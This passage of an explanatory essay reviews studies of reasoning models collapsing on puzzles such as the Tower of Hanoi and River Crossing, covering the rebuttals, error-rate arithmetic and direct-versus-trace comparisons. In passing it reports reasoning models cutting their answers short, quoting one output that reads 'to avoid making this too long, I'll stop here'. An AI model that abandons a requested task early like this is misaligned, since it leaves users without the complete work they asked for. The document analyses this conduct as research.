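The prompt explained the rules, and the model had to list every move. A program checked the list and marked the whole solution wrong if any move was illegal. Shojaee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and compared DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without reasoning training.

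On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when the models without reasoning could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. Reasoning raised the puzzle size at which performance collapsed, but both kinds of model scored zero on large puzzles.

Two further results suggested that the collapse was not only due to a shortage of computation. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up, describes this as a sign that the models implicitly recognised they couldn't finish. When the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle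 size.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiment had measured models' ability to write out answers more than their ability to reason. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections.

River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues tested models on such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They later removed these puzzles instead of using a boat for four, which they said would change the nature of the puzzle. The main finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs.

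Another objection was that some solutions exceeded the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the reasoning models were already failing at eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early, quoting one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This can't explain most of the failures either, because with eight disks the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves, so they weren't just cutting a correct list short.

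Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, but they could have recalled the program, since it is a common example in programming textbooks. In Chollet's terms, the models could fetch the program but couldn't reliably carry out its steps in writing.

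### Whether the collapse is sudden

Much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi follows from the length of the solutions. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of solving an $N$-disk puzzle is $p^{2^N-1}$. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy it would solve 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, so a model's score would collapse within a few disks even if its accuracy per move stayed the same.

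Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, random sampling, by making R1 always write its most probable token. R1 then collapsed with one disk fewer, so random sampling is not the main cause. Errors could still occur at a constant rate, since the most probable token can also be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are better evidence against a constant rate. It got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, so the larger puzzle seems to have made each move less reliable.

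The number of moves doesn't explain why some puzzles were so much harder than others. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet usually went wrong by about the fourth of the 11 moves in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that web pages contain few solved examples of River Crossing, which would make this another effect of distance from the training data, like the one in chess. Lawsen's explanation is that a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a search. Both could be true, and testing them separately would require an unfamiliar puzzle in which a simple rule also determines each move.

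In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for Checker Jumping, which again didn't help. But this algorithm tries moves and backtracks when they lead nowhere, so following it still requires searching. The Tower of Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that the models had trouble executing a known procedure.

The revision still relies on models from early 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the collapse with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Those successes depended on finding an argument, so they are little evidence of whether a 2026 model could write out a thousand mechanical moves without an error. Astra's long ARC-AGI-3 games are a closer comparison, but the game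 showed the model the new position after every move, whereas in Apple's puzzles a model has to keep track of the position itself.

### When direct answers do better

Writing out reasoning steps sometimes lowers accuracy. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), William Tong and Ege Çakar's summary of a paper of the same name, describes a dataset of over 23 million logic statements. Some parts are broad, with many varied problems that take a few steps each, like a round loaf. Others are deep, with little variety but a long chain of steps in each problem, like a baguette.

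*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) compares Qwen 2.5 Coder models that write out a reasoning trace with versions that answer directly. The versions with traces tended to do better on the broad parts, especially in larger models, but the direct versions did better on the deep parts, by as much as 50 points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

One might expect the opposite from the theorems on written reasoning, but those assume ideal weights. Tong and Çakar attribute the gap to long traces diluting the information needed for the answer. Errors can also build up over a long trace, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that answers directly may succeed on a narrow set of problems by exploiting a regularity they share, without any deduction. The 50-point gap is therefore good evidence that long traces can fail, but weaker evidence that the direct version had learned the logic.

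The researchers ran the written steps through Lean, a proof checker, and found that some correct answers had invalid steps. Zhao and colleagues' networks also reached correct answers through invalid steps when they applied two operations in the wrong order.

### Applying a known rule and finding a new one

Reasoning helps much more with some kinds of departure from the training data than with others. In an unfamiliar chess position, GPT-5 could use extra tokens to work out where the pieces were and which moves were legal. In a longer puzzle, extra tokens also came with more moves to get right. An "out-of-distribution" test can therefore favour reasoning if it changes a problem's content, or count against it if it changes the problem's length.

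In all of these tests, the model already knew the rules or was given them in the prompt. Chess has fixed rules, the ciphers were standard, and Apple's prompts explained each puzzle. Fluid intelligence, as Chollet uses the term, includes working out a rule from a few examples, which none of these tasks required. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is compatible with his claim that reasoning models can adapt to new tasks, since a model could infer a rule correctly and still make a mistake in 255 moves.

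The tests do count against the stronger claim that reasoning frees a model from its training data. Every reasoning model tested on material of varying familiarity did worse as the material became less familiar. But on randomly arranged chess pieces, having the same model reason more improved performance far more than the whole advance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 did without reasoning. That is hard to explain if scaling test-time reasoning and scaling training are interchangeable.
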